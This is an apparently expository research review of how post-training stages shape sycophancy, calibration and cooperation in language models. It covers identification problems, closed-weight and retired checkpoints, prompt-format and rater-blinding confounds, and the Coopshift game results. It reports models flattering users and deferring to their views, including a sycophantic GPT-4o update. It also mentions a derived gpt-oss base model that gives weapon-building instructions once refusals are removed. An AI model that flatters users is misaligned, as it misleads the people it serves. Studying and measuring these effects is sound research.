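The three sycophancy studies disagree, but anyone can download their checkpoints and check the results. That isn't possible with the models most people talk to. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main chatbots private, and some other developers publish only the finished model's weights. Outsiders know about the earlier stages of these models mainly from the developers' own measurements and a few base models that have since gone offline.

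### Why testing more chatbots doesn't help

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much post-training adds to sycophancy and tests twenty closed chatbots. The score of model $i$ is

$$y_i=b_i+t_iP_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the score its base model would get, $t_i$ is the change made by post-training, and $P_i$ is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. Every chatbot on the list has $P_i=1$, so the researcher only ever sees the sum $b_i+t_i$. Another twenty chatbots would give twenty more sums. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of data of this kind can separate the two terms. Llama 2's base and chat models at least reveal the total effect of post-training, and a closed model doesn't reveal even that. Naboulsi's comparison of training stages for fabricated citations likewise rests entirely on open checkpoints.

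Comparing a closed chatbot with an open base model, in place of its own unreleased one, doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The difference between their scores is $t_i+(b_i-b_{\mathrm{open}})$, where $t_i$ is the effect of post-training and the part in brackets is the difference between the two base models. That second difference could be large. The three open base models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 59.0 and 78.4 on SycEval.

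### What else closed access blocks

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three further obstacles and identifies which conclusions each one threatens.

One difficulty with closed models is the versioning problem, which is that a company can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. The GPT-3.5 versions in that study are no longer available.

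It is hard to tell how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from preference training, because the company may also add a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a memory of past conversations, and it chooses how to sample the words. A warm, agreeable answer could come from preference tuning or from an instruction in the system prompt to be warm. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt used on its website than without a system prompt.

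Closed models mostly return only text, but many tests, including Yao and colleagues' "push" and Zephyr's implicit reward, need the probability of a reply that the researcher supplies. Some companies provide probabilities for the words the model wrote, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides them for words the user chooses. Asking the model how likely it was to say something else doesn't solve this, because it has no access to its own probabilities.

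| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how often one model does it | Needs fixed versions | Enough |
| Compare models | Also needs the model separated from the system around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Also needs more than text | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from internals | Not possible | Sometimes enough |

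Anyone can show that a closed chatbot flatters its users, but explaining why it does so is much harder. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally use the systems people use.

Studying a model before and after preference training requires more than open weights. An open-weight model released only in its finished form avoids all three obstacles but provides no checkpoint from before preference training. Michaelov and colleagues say that questions about training data often require checkpoints and the data itself, and they name OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM as the most open families.

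### GPT-4's lost calibration

Developers can compare their own models before and after preference training, even when outsiders can't. The best-known example is OpenAI's test of GPT-4's calibration, published when the model came out in 2023.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

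$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $k$, $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ is their average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 75 right, that group has a gap of 0.15.

On part of the MMLU exam, GPT-4's probabilities were off by an average of less than one percentage point before post-training (a calibration error of 0.007) and about seven points afterwards (0.074).

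This can happen without a loss of accuracy. Suppose a hypothetical model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions, and is right 70% of the time. If training triples the odds of each top answer, the model's confidence rises to 87.5%, but its answers and accuracy stay the same. Yao and colleagues found similar firmness in post-trained open models.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 at only two points in training, so the comparison can't show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning harmed its calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration in open models, and that three further epochs of RLHF caused no significant additional harm. If GPT-4 behaved the same way, RLHF was not the main cause. But the instruction data came from Alpaca and was written by another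 language model, and the paper also found that badly distributed synthetic data does more harm. OpenAI's SFT data may have been quite different.

Other work attributes more of the miscalibration to preference tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes poor calibration as a universal problem in preference-aligned models, across different models and methods. The problem could still begin during SFT, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages better, using a Mistral 7B base model, an SFT model and a DPO model from one lineage. It also reports that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration. If a chatbot reasons before answering, its overconfidence might therefore come partly from that reasoning, and not only from its raters' preferences.

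Rewarding benchmark scores, like rewarding approval, could make a model overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so optimising for benchmark scores rewards guessing. The paper still cites OpenAI's report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. More than three years after that report, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat the original measurement.

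### Sycophancy before any RLHF

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested private models of different sizes, each at several points during RLHF. In a typical question, a user introduces herself as a language researcher, says recent work in her field has been remarkable, and asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's view.

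Sycophancy rose steeply with model size. The largest models, at 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about language research and philosophy. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the models were already sycophantic at zero steps. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that preference tuning did not cause the sycophancy, at least in Anthropic's models.

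*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* ran the language-research questions on the base models OpenAI then offered and got a very different result. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and its successor, davinci-002, 53.5%, where 50% is neutral. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic.

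Perez suggested that the two analyses might have used different statistics. Anthropic had counted how often the sycophantic answer was the more likely one, whereas the OpenAI test averaged its probability. A model that gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 55% on every question would score 100% on Anthropic's measure but 55% on the OpenAI test's. However, recalculating the OpenAI results Anthropic's way barely changed them. Adding the words that Anthropic's prompt used to introduce the answer also made little difference, moving davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

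It was still unclear what "zero steps" meant. In Anthropic's earlier work, RLHF began from a model already trained to behave as though it had read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If Perez and colleagues had started from such a model, the flat line would show only that reinforcement learning added little to behavior the model had just learned. Participants in the discussion took Perez's reply to a question about this to mean that the model was an ordinary base model, which makes the difference from OpenAI's models harder to explain.

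Pretraining data is one possible cause. A commenter observed that people agree on some websites and argue on others, so a base model's behavior should depend on what it was trained on. Results from open models fall in between. Yang and colleagues' base models sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time on Anthropic's opinion questions, and Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested. Anthropic's base models were therefore quite plausibly sycophantic too, but checking whether the effect was as large as reported would require their weights.

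The label for a training method may also explain little about a model's behavior. OpenAI used the label "FeedME" for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, meaning supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated highly. But text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why without the training data or the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning.

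### The update that only OpenAI could diagnose

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI traced the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The new reward based on these reactions had weakened the influence of other reward models that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in trials liked it. The company restored an earlier version a few days later.

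This is better evidence about human approval than anything from Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, because the feedback came from real users of a commercial chatbot. But outsiders have to take the diagnosis on trust, because they had neither the reward models nor a version trained without the new signal. They also couldn't treat two successive versions of ChatGPT as a clean before-and-after pair, since they didn't know everything that had changed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists February 2026 as the end of API access to the model that tracked ChatGPT's version.

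### Base models that outsiders could once use

OpenAI used to sell access to base models through its Completions API, an interface that continues whatever text the user sends. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) that two new models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, would replace the four original GPT-3 base models in January 2024. It said the change was partly to make better use of its computing capacity, and that it had no plans to release new models through that interface.

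Both replacements are now retired. Microsoft's *Legacy models* page lists January 2025 as their retirement date on its cloud service. OpenAI scheduled its own shutdown for 28 September 2026, and by mid-November its list of upcoming retirements no longer included them. OpenAI says that retired models accept no requests through the standard API, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. The sycophancy test on davinci-002 is therefore now as hard to repeat as Anthropic's.

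Access to GPT-4's base model depended on personal connections. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, ran the language-research questions on it and reported in a comment that it agreed with the user on 56.7% of 1,000 questions. If the answers were independent, the margin of error is about three points, so the model leaned only slightly towards the user. Another commenter believed that OpenAI also gave some outside researchers access. Gao's figure is useful, but one number in a comment doesn't replace a study. A reader asked for the result after RLHF, which a before-and-after comparison would need.

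Retirements also affect research on open series. GPT-4o rated most of Tülu 3's preference pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged half of OLMo 3's. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Researchers will still have the saved ratings and can repeat the training, but after that date they won't be able to use the same judge to rate new pairs, such as to test whether it rates a flattering reply above a candid one.

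### A model without safeguards is not a "before"

Companies sometimes report results for another version of a closed model, and readers can easily mistake that version for an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, and both have been through post-training. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Comparing the two would show the effect of the safeguards, not the effect of post-training.

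The system card for Claude Opus 5 also covers a "helpful-only" version, meaning a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. When tested on running influence campaigns, this version fell well short of operating autonomously, while the fully trained model refused. Anthropic needs such a version to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. It used one again when it tested Mythos 5.1.

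A helpful-only model is more like a parallel version of the final model than an earlier checkpoint, and it may have had just as much training on raters' preferences. If flattery comes from raters preferring pleasing answers, both models should flatter, so finding equal flattery in the two would not be evidence against preference tuning as the cause.

### Open weights, no base

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They come in two sizes, 20B and 120B. OpenAI had already trained both to reason and follow instructions, and it didn't publish their base models.

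Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, released gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version that continues ordinary text and no longer reasons by default. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports Morris's claim that the model reproduces the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities the base model gave to different texts, "with some error". He does not claim to have recovered the original weights.

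That error is hard to measure because doing so would require the real base model, which would make the reconstruction unnecessary. Morris made gpt-oss-20b-base by training the finished gpt-oss-20b a little further, so it is also the later checkpoint of the two. Comparing them measures what Morris's training changed, which matches what OpenAI's post-training changed only if Morris's training undid all of those changes and altered nothing else.

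The gpt-oss reconstruction may not have fully removed the effects of post-training. Given a prompt laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes acts like a polite chatbot, and in the original chat template it can still reason, though slightly less well. But these behaviors might not come from post-training. Olmo 3's base model was trained on billions of tokens of instructions and worked reasoning before post-training began, and if OpenAI did something similar, the real gpt-oss base might act like a chatbot too. A researcher who found flattery in the reconstruction therefore couldn't tell whether it was left over from post-training or was already in the base model.

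A researcher could test the method by applying it to the final Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 model and comparing the result with the real base model on sycophancy and citations as well as general text. Morris planned to try the method on Alibaba's Qwen models next. A good match with a real base model would make the gpt-oss version more credible, but OpenAI's post-training may have been harder to undo.

Alibaba's Qwen3 release in 2025 included base models at most sizes but not at 32B. This matters for the sycophancy dispute because Qwen3-32B is the stronger of the two models used to generate OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs. Blank and colleagues could measure how often it backs down after an objection, but nobody outside Alibaba can directly test whether it learned this from its own preference tuning.

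| Model | Finished model | Base model | SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Retired in 2026 | Never public | Never public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Trusted partners only | Not public | Not public |
| gpt-oss-20b | Download | Not released, one outside approximation | Not released |
| Qwen3-32B | Download | Not released | Not released |
| Llama 3.1 | Download | Download | Not released |
| Tülu 3, Olmo 3 | Download | Download | Download |

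### Reasons for withholding, and how good they are

The most serious reason to withhold a base model is the risk of misuse. A base model has not been trained to refuse, and Morris's version of gpt-oss will give weapon-building instructions that the original would refuse to give. This is a strong argument against releasing the base weights of a closed frontier model. It is much weaker for a model whose finished weights are already public, since one student removed the refusals from gpt-oss in less than two weeks.

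The safety argument for withholding checkpoints is weaker still for SFT models, which can usually refuse harmful requests. Tülu 3's 8B SFT model refused more jailbreaks than the final model did. A developer willing to publish the final model of such a series would have little safety reason to withhold the SFT model.

Developers also worry about rivals. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing secrecy around commercial models to companies' wish to keep a competitive advantage. A good base model is expensive to make, and a competitor could build its own product on it. Hosted access would keep the weights private, but detailed probabilities would still help a rival train an imitation. This commercial risk is real even if access would be valuable to science.

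Computing cost, which OpenAI cited in 2023, is a reason not to keep an old model running continuously for a few users, but it doesn't explain why a company can't store the weights and load them for an afternoon.

Publishing a base model also has practical benefits. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing its weights. Users can't apply this method to a model whose base isn't public.

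### What could fill the gap

The easiest option is to study a small open series and assume that closed models resemble it. This assumption is safer for some behaviours than for others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the calibration of base models hardly depends on size, and that even models of a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, however, found that calibration improved with size during pretraining, so the evidence is mixed even for calibration.

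Results from one open series aren't enough to predict how DPO affects sycophancy in closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. DPO made OLMo 3 give way to plain objections much more often and Tülu 3 slightly less often, so even the direction of the effect differed between two series from the same institute. Findings that hold across several unrelated base models, such as Yao and colleagues' result on deference to claims in the prompt, are safer to extend. Researchers can also use open series to discover mechanisms, such as the way neutral-looking preference pairs can carry a trait, which developers could then look for in their own data.

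Supervised access would let researchers study models closer to the ones people use. Michaelov and colleagues say that companies could let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and host language models without the surrounding system, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3. The technology for more detailed access already exists, since the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart let researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models remotely. Companies already vet people for access to riskier systems, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. A company that can give trusted partners a model with its cyber safeguards lifted could probably give a few sycophancy researchers a base model on similar terms. The main weakness is that the company would choose the researchers and could end their access.

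A more modest proposal is for developers to run tests designed by outside researchers. The researchers would fix the prompts, scoring and predictions in advance, as Naboulsi did for fabricated citations. The developer would then run the test on its base, SFT, preference-tuned and final checkpoints, without releasing the weights. It would return every reply, though it could withhold the few that were dangerous to publish.

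Naboulsi's test requires 3,600 answers per checkpoint, or 14,400 for a series of four, a negligible amount of computing for a company that serves millions of people a day.

Trusting the results is harder, because the developer could choose a flattering checkpoint or agree to publish only if it liked the results. A public commitment before the run to release the results would help prevent selective publication. To address the choice of checkpoint, the developer would need to state exactly what training each one had received, since the argument over Perez's "zero steps" began with an unclear label. Researchers could also ask the developer to run the same code on Olmo 3, then compare the output with their own. This would catch mistakes in the set-up but not the deliberate substitution of one private checkpoint for another.

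## Differences between series that still confound comparisons

When a developer publishes every stage, anyone can measure what changed between two checkpoints. Explaining that change or comparing it with the change in another series is harder, because each team used its own base model, data, judges and algorithm.

| Series | Base model | Who wrote the SFT responses | Who judged preferences | Preference method | Later stages | Public |
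|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Llama 2 | Mostly paid annotators | Paid annotators | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Extra fine-tuning rounds | Base and final weights |
| Pythia summariser | Pythia | People | People | PPO | None | Every stage, with repeated runs |
| OpenAssistant | LLaMA | Volunteers | Volunteers | PPO | None | SFT, reward and RLHF models |
| Beaver | LLaMA | A language model | Crowdworkers | PPO with a safety constraint | None | SFT, reward, cost and RLHF models, comparisons |
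| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | DPO | None | Every stage, SFT and DPO data |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | Language models and people | Mostly GPT-4o | Length-normalised DPO | RLVR | Every stage, post-training data |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 | Largely language models | GPT-4.1 for about half the pairs, model strength for the rest | DPO | RLVR | Every stage, all training data |
| SmolLM3 | SmolLM3 | Largely language models | AI judges or model strength | APO | Weight merging | Every stage |

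Every series with human judges used PPO, and every series with AI judges used DPO or a closely related algorithm. The algorithm is therefore a confound when comparing human and AI judges, because it differs along with the type of judge and could also explain a difference in the models' behavior. If the models trained with human judges flattered users more, nobody could tell from these releases whether the judges or the algorithm was responsible.

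Neighbouring checkpoints within one series share a base model and a team, so comparing them avoids many confounds, but not all.

### Base models that have already seen chat data

If a base model has already learned some of an assistant's habits, subtracting its score from the SFT model's score understates the effect of training on conversations. Olmo 3 is a documented case, because its midtraining mix includes assistant-style data. For models from less open developers, the evidence has to come from how the base model behaves.

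In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models on tool use, using the chat template of each model's post-trained version. Six never completed a task. The other two, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, completed 19% and 26% of tasks on the first attempt. The test required tool calls in a strict format, so these two had probably been trained on something like it before post-training began.

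Arcee AI has tried to publish a cleaner starting point. Its *Trinity Large* announces a model of about 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. The release includes TrueBase, a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee AI had added any instruction data or begun annealing (lowering the learning rate late in training). *Trinity-Large-Base* describes the completed base model, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens and also went through annealing and training on longer texts.

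Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* describes a chat model made by lightly post-training the completed base, not TrueBase. The completed base differs from TrueBase in having 7 trillion more tokens of training, added instruction data, longer texts and a falling learning rate. If it produces more flattery than TrueBase, instruction data is only one possible cause.

The learning rate could also affect the comparison. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee cut it to a tenth of its peak during the decay phase and to a twentieth while extending the context. A model usually performs worse while training at the peak rate than after the rate has come down. Some of TrueBase's mistakes may therefore come from its high learning rate rather than from the absence of chat data.

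"No instruction data" also means only that Arcee added none, and web text now includes many chatbot answers. Similarly, according to its model card, Arcee saved the smaller *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* checkpoint before a training phase rich in mathematics and code, but the model had already trained on significant amounts of both.

TrueBase would be most useful as the starting point for an experiment. A researcher could anneal two copies in the same way, except that only one sees instruction data, and use the other as the baseline. The same experiment would take less compute with the 26B Trinity Mini checkpoint. Researchers who can't train models could report two baselines, such as Olmo 3's checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the end of base training. This problem affects comparisons between SFT and preference tuning much less, because both checkpoints inherit the same base.

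An SFT model's parent is not always the obvious base model. The developers of InternLM2 published two base models, one with extra pretraining, and *Coopshift* found from a model card that the SFT model was trained from the one without it. The SFT release of SmolLM2, a small Hugging Face model, lists a parent that may not be the published base model *Coopshift* tested. If the two differ, that difference accounts for part of the measured contrast between SmolLM2's base and SFT models.

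### Prompt format

A base model continues plain text, while a post-trained model takes input formatted with a chat template. To measure how much this difference matters, Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks in which a model must use tools or shop on a simulated website.

The finished models used their own chat templates. The base models used a harness, software that turns the conversation into plain text. It lists the tools as Python functions, specifies a fixed format for calls, and stops the model when it starts writing the user's next message or inventing a tool's output. The instructions contain no solved example.

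For eight pairs, they also tried both formats on both models. These are the results for the 31B Gemma 4 on the tool-use test, as the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts:

| | Chat template | Plain-text harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| Post-trained | 83.0% | 21.5% |

Post-training appears to add 83 points when both models get the chat template, and to remove 65 when both get plain text. When each model gets the format that suits it, the difference is −3.5 points. Giving both models the same prompt favours the one better suited to that format.

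The size of this bias depends on the test. On ACEBench, a mix of mostly short tool-use tasks, the eight base models averaged 89.2% with the chat template and 87.7% with the harness.

The order of the options can also confound comparisons on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues found that their three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of opinion questions. They declined to score these models because the results would have reflected the order of the options rather than the models' opinions.

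Format can also decide the sign of a headline result. Finished models usually solved more tasks on the first attempt, but base models often solved more when they had many attempts. On the shopping benchmark, the Gemma base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished model. Oh and colleagues summarise the difference with a "sharpening tax":

$$S(K)=\frac{\text{pass@}K-m(K)}{1-\text{pass@}1},\qquad \text{tax}(K)=S_{\text{base}}(K)-S_{\text{post}}(K)$$

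Here pass@$k$ is the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts, and $m(K)$ is the average of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@$(K-1)$. $S$ measures how much a model gains from retries, relative to how often it fails at first. It is zero if retries never help. Take two invented models with three attempts each:

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | S(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 35% | 47% | 0.24 |
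| Post-trained | 50% | 55% | 57% | 0.09 |

The tax is 0.15. A positive tax means that retries became less useful after post-training, not that the model became worse. In this example, the post-trained model is better at every budget.

With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Post-training had left more tasks that the models either always or never solved. For Gemma on the shopping benchmark, the share of tasks solved on only some attempts fell from 87.6% to 30.0%, while the share always solved rose from zero to 26.0% and the share never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

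If the researchers had used the chat template throughout, six of the eight base models in the format test would have scored zero on tool use at every budget up to 32. Their $S$ would have been zero, so the tax could not have been positive. The finding therefore depends on the harness, though the harness is a reasonable choice. Oh and colleagues call their analysis observational because the developers don't disclose their training data. The researchers also can't tell which training stage caused the tax, because they have only a base and a finished model.

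When two checkpoints expect different prompt formats, the remedy is to run both checkpoints in both formats and report all four scores, with each model's own format as the main comparison. SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints normally share a template, so the problem mostly disappears between them.

### Raters who recognise the base model

Wen and colleagues did not tell their evaluators which version had written each answer. This made sense for an SFT model and its RLHF successor, which were both trained to answer in the same form, but it would probably fail with a base model. Base models ramble, write the user's next message, and rarely use a chatbot's headings and bullet points, so a rater can often recognise one within a line or two.

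If raters can recognize which model wrote a reply, their expectations bias the comparison. In a hypothetical example, a base model and a chat model both clearly flatter the user in 30% of replies and write something ambiguous in another 20%. A rater who believes that chatbots flatter people may count the ambiguous replies as flattery only when they look like a chatbot's. The rater would then record flattery in 30% of the base model's replies and 50% of the chat model's, although the two models flatter users equally often.

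An AI judge can be biased without identifying the source of an answer, since it may prefer long answers or a familiar style. That bias would inflate the apparent benefit of post-training in quality ratings.

Cleaning up the base model's replies helps, but it changes what the study measures. Researchers can remove extra turns and strip formatting without much loss. Dropping incoherent replies is riskier because it can shift the results. In Yang and colleagues' test, counting only coherent replies raised the rate at which OLMo 3's base model validated users by about 21 percentage points. Studies should report the rate with and without the incoherent replies.

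Researchers can also check blinding directly by asking raters to guess which checkpoint produced each reply. With 100 independent guesses between two checkpoints, chance alone would usually give between 40 and 60 correct. A rater who gets 80 right is not blind, even if the study describes the ratings as blind.

The SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints are again the better-matched pair because both write like assistants, though preference tuning often makes replies longer. Raters should make the same guesses for this pair, and researchers should compare replies of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did with summaries.

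### What a stage inherits

Published series usually show only one order of stages. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives the best picture of what this hides. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on survey answers from contrasting groups, divided by party, education or religion. The five training paths were:

- SFT alone;
- SFT, then DPO;
- SFT, then GRPO;
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO;
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO.

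Amplification measures how far each model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions where it sides with either party, the amplification is 15 percentage points.

All five training paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. The path mattered more than the base model or the kind of group. SFT alone and the paths ending in DPO amplified the imbalance strongly. Paths ending in GRPO amplified it less, and DPO followed by GRPO amplified it least. On questions outside the training data, opinions shifted in the same direction but by less.

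Liu and colleagues suggest that the order of DPO and GRPO matters because GRPO learns by comparing several answers that the model has just produced. DPO makes the model very confident, so its answers come out the same and get equal rewards, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. DPO doesn't need varied answers from the current model, so it can still have a strong effect after GRPO.

This explanation also fits their attempts to remove an existing opinion. SFT could bring a strongly partisan model back to neutral with a roughly balanced mix of examples, but DPO needed a clear majority from the other side. For some starting models, no mix restored neutrality on the paths that included GRPO, and the path from DPO to GRPO kept the strongest trace of its starting point. A small difference between stages may therefore mean that the training signal was weak, or that an earlier stage had made the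 model hard to change.

Two models with the same score can have different training histories. Liu and colleagues trained models in two stages, after which a test of opinions alone would have rated all of them neutral. They then told the models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Models that had been neutral throughout changed 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had first learned a partisan opinion and then returned to neutral changed only 5 to 7%.

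A model can also inherit opinions from a different model. The researchers had teacher models with opposite leanings answer ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, then trained smaller student models on the answers. The students' opinions moved towards their teachers' for every training path, task set and kind of group, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. The experiment supports the suspicion that synthetic SFT data passes on preferences from the models that wrote it.

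What a stage inherits from earlier training can make its effect look stronger or weaker, so there is no standard correction. The remedy is to start several kinds of training from the same checkpoint. The eight public models tuned from a Zephyr-style SFT checkpoint already allow this for preference methods, but comparing different orders of stages would require training new models. Liu and colleagues' models learned mostly to pick numbered survey options, so the ranking of methods based on them may not hold for flattery in conversation.

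### Unequal stages, longer replies and merged weights

If SFT changes a behaviour more than DPO does, one possible reason is that the model had more SFT. It is surprisingly hard to say what "more" means. For Zephyr, three reasonable measures disagree:

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed, counting repeats | About 200,000 conversations | About 192,000 pairs |
| Updates to the weights | About 390 | About 6,000 |
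| Updates × peak learning rate | 0.0078 | 0.0030 |

The SFT and DPO stages are about equal by the first measure. DPO is 15 times larger by the second, and SFT is 2.6 times larger by the third, which is a crude guide to how far the weights could move. A claim such as "SFT matters more than DPO" therefore applies only to the two stages compared, whose sizes the developer chose for reasons other than comparing them.

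Comparing total effects favours the stage that changed the weights more. To compare the methods themselves, researchers need runs of equal size on the same data. Tunstall and colleagues came close by giving one Zephyr variant extra SFT on the preferred responses that another variant used for DPO. Where a developer has published checkpoints from within a stage, researchers can instead plot the behaviour against the number of training examples, without training new models.

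Longer replies can inflate a measured rate of flattery. If each sentence had an independent 2% chance of flattering the user, 18% of ten-sentence replies would contain flattery, compared with 33% of twenty-sentence replies. A preference stage that only doubled the length would therefore seem to have made the model more sycophantic. A study should report the rates per reply and per sentence, because the first reflects what a user experiences, while a rise in the second is better evidence that the model has become more sycophantic.

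Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, as they did for SmolLM3's final checkpoint and Olmo 3's 32B base. A merged model's behaviour may not fall between those of its parents. Olmo 3's merged base, for example, scores higher in mathematics than either parent. It is therefore hard to predict which way merging will bias a comparison. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with SmolLM3 by using the checkpoint from just before the merge, which is public.

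### What "aligned" can mean

*Coopshift*, the broadest comparison of training stages so far, tests whether models keep cooperating when they play each other repeatedly. It applies the same procedure to a base model, an SFT model and a later "aligned" model from each of seven series, for a total of 21 checkpoints.

One of its games has three players, each with one point to keep or contribute. Each contribution gives every player 0.6 points, including the contributor. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 if nobody does. But a player who keeps the point while the other two contribute ends up with 2.2, so there is always an incentive to keep it.

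Copies of one checkpoint play for 200 rounds and can see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Previous work had found that models often cooperate less when they can see more history. *Coopshift* measures this change at every stage, averaged over six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative choice:

| Series | "Aligned" method | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | DPO | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
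| SmolLM2 | DPO | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Zephyr | DPO | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| InternLM2 | RLHF | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Mean | | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the SFT models and 11 in the aligned ones. Most of the increase in this effect had happened by the end of SFT.

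Because the players are copies of the same model, moving to a later stage changes a player and its partners at once. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed SFT and aligned checkpoints the same records of past rounds in the contribution game. When the instructions said that play would probably continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16.3 points in the SFT models and 22.0 in the aligned ones. The fall in contributions therefore doesn't come only from having less cooperative partners.

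**Seven series, not thousands of games.** The study first averages all of a series' runs, payoffs and games into one number per stage, subtracts one stage from another within the series, and only then averages across the seven. This is the right order. In the contribution game, 90.8% of the variation in the difference between SFT and base came from differences between series, and little came from changing the payoffs. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 56 combinations of seven series and eight payoff settings carry about as much information as

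$$\frac{56}{1+(8-1)\times 0.908}\approx 7.6$$

independent results. Treating all 56 as separate cases would make the average look far more certain than it is.

When each series contributes one value, the extra fall at SFT averages 6.9 points (95% interval about 0.2 to 13.7). The further fall from SFT to the aligned model averages 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. So the study gives some evidence that SFT strengthens the effect and much weaker evidence that later training does.

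The seven series may not be fully independent, because Ai2 post-trained both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and Hugging Face post-trained both Zephyr and SmolLM2, although no two series share a base model. Averaging within each of those teams first leaves five values, with a mean extra fall at SFT of 5.5 points and an interval that includes zero.

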